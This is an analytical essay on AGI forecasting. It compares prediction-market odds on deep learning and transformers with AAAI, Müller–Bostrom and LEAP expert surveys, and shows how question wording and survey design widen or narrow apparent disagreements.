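If the creators follow the ordinary meaning of "wall", both markets should resolve NO. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long they would take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median forecast among experts the institute surveyed that spring was 3.4 hours by the end of the year, so most of the progress they expected by December had already happened by 8 May.

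*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, splits the dispute about scaling into whether it will keep producing more capable systems and whether those capabilities will ever be enough for AGI. The wall markets concern only the first question, so a NO doesn't settle the second. The markets also don't distinguish transformers from other deep networks, or pretraining gains from reinforcement learning gains.

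A YES would have been evidence against a YES on RedderThanEver's question about tweaking current LLMs. It would have mattered less for Barnett's deep-learning question, because deep learning could stall for ten years, recover with a new idea and still produce the first AGI.

### What AAAI's members doubted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its 2025 presidential panel report, and 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. This seems to contrast sharply with the 95% that Metaculus users give to deep learning.

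According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part in the survey. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people. If everyone answered them, it represents about 360. People who chose to answer the AGI questions may also have stronger views on AGI than other members.

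Journalists' descriptions of the result make the contrast look smaller or larger. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows "current AI approaches" to language models in its headline. Someone can doubt language models and still be sure that AGI will come from deep learning, as Yann LeCun seems to. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* says AAAI wanted to know whether neural networks alone would be enough, and the vast majority said no. This is closer to a rejection of deep learning, although a system could be "based on" deep learning without using only neural networks.

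### How much of the gap is wording?

The 76% is a share of people, while the 95% is a median probability. If every AAAI respondent had given scaling a 25% chance of producing AGI, all of them could have answered "unlikely", and the share would have been 100% even though nobody thought failure was certain.

The two questions also cover different sets of methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the current paradigm narrowly, as pretraining large transformers on human-generated data, fine-tuning them in several stages and then freezing their weights. It calls other directions that many researchers already pursue with frontier-scale models "evolutions" of this paradigm, and predicts that AGI will need some of them. People who agree could reasonably tell AAAI that scaling alone is unlikely to work, while giving deep learning a probability of 95% or more.

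A paradigm shift in that paper's sense might not mean abandoning deep learning. The paper's examples include pretraining by reinforcement learning and explicit models of the world, both of which developers could implement with deep networks. Other examples, such as analog computing and spiking neurons (units that communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do), would be harder to classify.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, includes more methods in the current paradigm. Its examples include the approach behind AlphaGo, which combines deep reinforcement learning with search while the system is running. An AAAI respondent who expected AGI to come from a general version of AlphaGo might therefore have answered either way, depending on what they thought "current approaches" covered.

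The forecasting-platform question closest to AAAI's is RedderThanEver's on Manifold, where traders gave a 19% chance that tweaking current LLMs will lead to AGI. Anyone who agrees with that estimate would presumably call the outcome "unlikely", so the traders and the surveyed researchers appear to agree on this question.

But wording can explain the whole gap only if the doubters expect nearly every alternative to be deep learning too. Suppose a respondent gives scaled-up current approaches, which are all deep learning, a 20% chance of producing the first AGI. To match the Metaculus median of 95% for deep learning overall, they must give a 94% chance that an AGI produced any other way would also use it, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.94 is about 0.95. If they give a 60% chance instead, their total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%, which is a real disagreement of 27 points with the median.

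Another AAAI result suggests that some respondents think this way. Participants estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) that a system needs for human-level reasoning. About 62% said at least half, including 25% who said at least three quarters. The other 38% said a quarter or less.

"Half" is ambiguous here, since it could mean half of the code, the computation or the credit. "Symbolic" is also a broad term. Scientific American's article counts ordinary programming languages such as Python as symbolic, and gives AlphaGo as an example of a system that combines neural networks with symbolic methods. It also describes the Program-Aided Language model, in which an LLM turns a task into Python code, uses the code to solve it, and puts the result back into words. If respondents had such systems in mind, they could ask for a large symbolic share and still expect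 an AGI that most people would describe as based on deep learning.

Some combinations fit that description less well. The researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system in which a neural network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. According to Mao, a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needs a tenth as many, or a hundredth as many to reach 92%. If the first AGI works like this, with hand-written logic doing the reasoning, Barnett's question will be much harder to resolve.

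Researchers also disagree about whether such combinations are a good idea. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of their best-known advocates, while Rich Sutton told *Nature* that adding a more manually crafted, symbolic part "is probably a mistake". Most of the contrast between 76% and 95% probably comes from the wording, but AAAI's members seem less sure of deep learning than Metaculus users are. The survey can't show how much less, because no respondent gave a probability for deep learning. Its results are from March 2025 or earlier, so they predate most of the recent progress in reasoning models and agents.

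Small changes in wording can greatly change researchers' answers. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers described advanced AI in two ways. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance that they could do every occupation was 2116. As *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* points out, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Since such similar descriptions can produce answers 69 years apart, it would be unwise to read much into a gap between forecasts for "scaling up current AI approaches" and "based on deep learning".

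### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine able to match a typical person in most professions. Respondents could choose as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
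| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Embodied systems | 35% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 33% |
| Brain emulation | 29% |
| Evolutionary algorithms | 29% |
| Other methods that some researcher already knows | 24% |
| Systems based on logic | 21% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 21% |
| No method will ever contribute | 18% |
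| Swarm intelligence | 14% |
| Robotics | 4% |
| Bayesian nets | 3% |

The approaches in fourth, fifth and sixth place (neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets) together describe modern deep learning fairly well. More people chose cognitive science than chose any one of these three. The survey began in November 2012, just as deep networks were starting to take over image labelling, so many respondents probably hadn't yet seen how well this combination could work.

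These percentages can't be read as probabilities, because the average respondent ticked nearly five options, and someone who ticked neural networks may have expected them to play only a supporting role. Some answers also look careless. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only two answered "never" when asked by what year such a machine would have a 10% chance of existing. Müller and Bostrom included the list partly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance".

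The result also depended heavily on whom they asked. Of the 549 people they invited from four groups, 170 replied. Among participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, 46% chose brain emulation, while none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors did. The conference participants made up about 33 of the roughly 49 people who chose emulation, so it would have ranked much lower with fewer of them. The most cited authors were closer to the 1% or 2% chance that Metaculus users have given emulation since 2024, although the survey respondents were choosing approaches that would contribute, while Metaculus users were forecasting which approach will succeed first.

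### What recent expert panels add

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters every month. In April and May 2026, it asked them which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. This is the closest recent equivalent to Müller and Bostrom's question, but the institute's published highlights give forecasts of dates and effects, not methods.

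The dates are still relevant to the architecture questions. The institute counts a system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date of agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

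Such forecasts are easy to misquote because panelists are predicting each other's opinions. In an earlier round, the institute asked them what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for 2030, and reported the average of 23% for "rapid" progress as if it were a probability. It reworded the result after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A panelist should have answered 23% if they were certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid", but also if they saw a 23% chance that all of them would and a 77% chance that none would.

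Robincvgr's transformer market resolves N/A if no AGI arrives by 2049. Under the institute's definition, the median forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the market would probably be cancelled if it used that definition. Its 44% for transformers would then not apply to most of the futures these experts foresee, in which developers have had more than twenty years to replace today's architectures.
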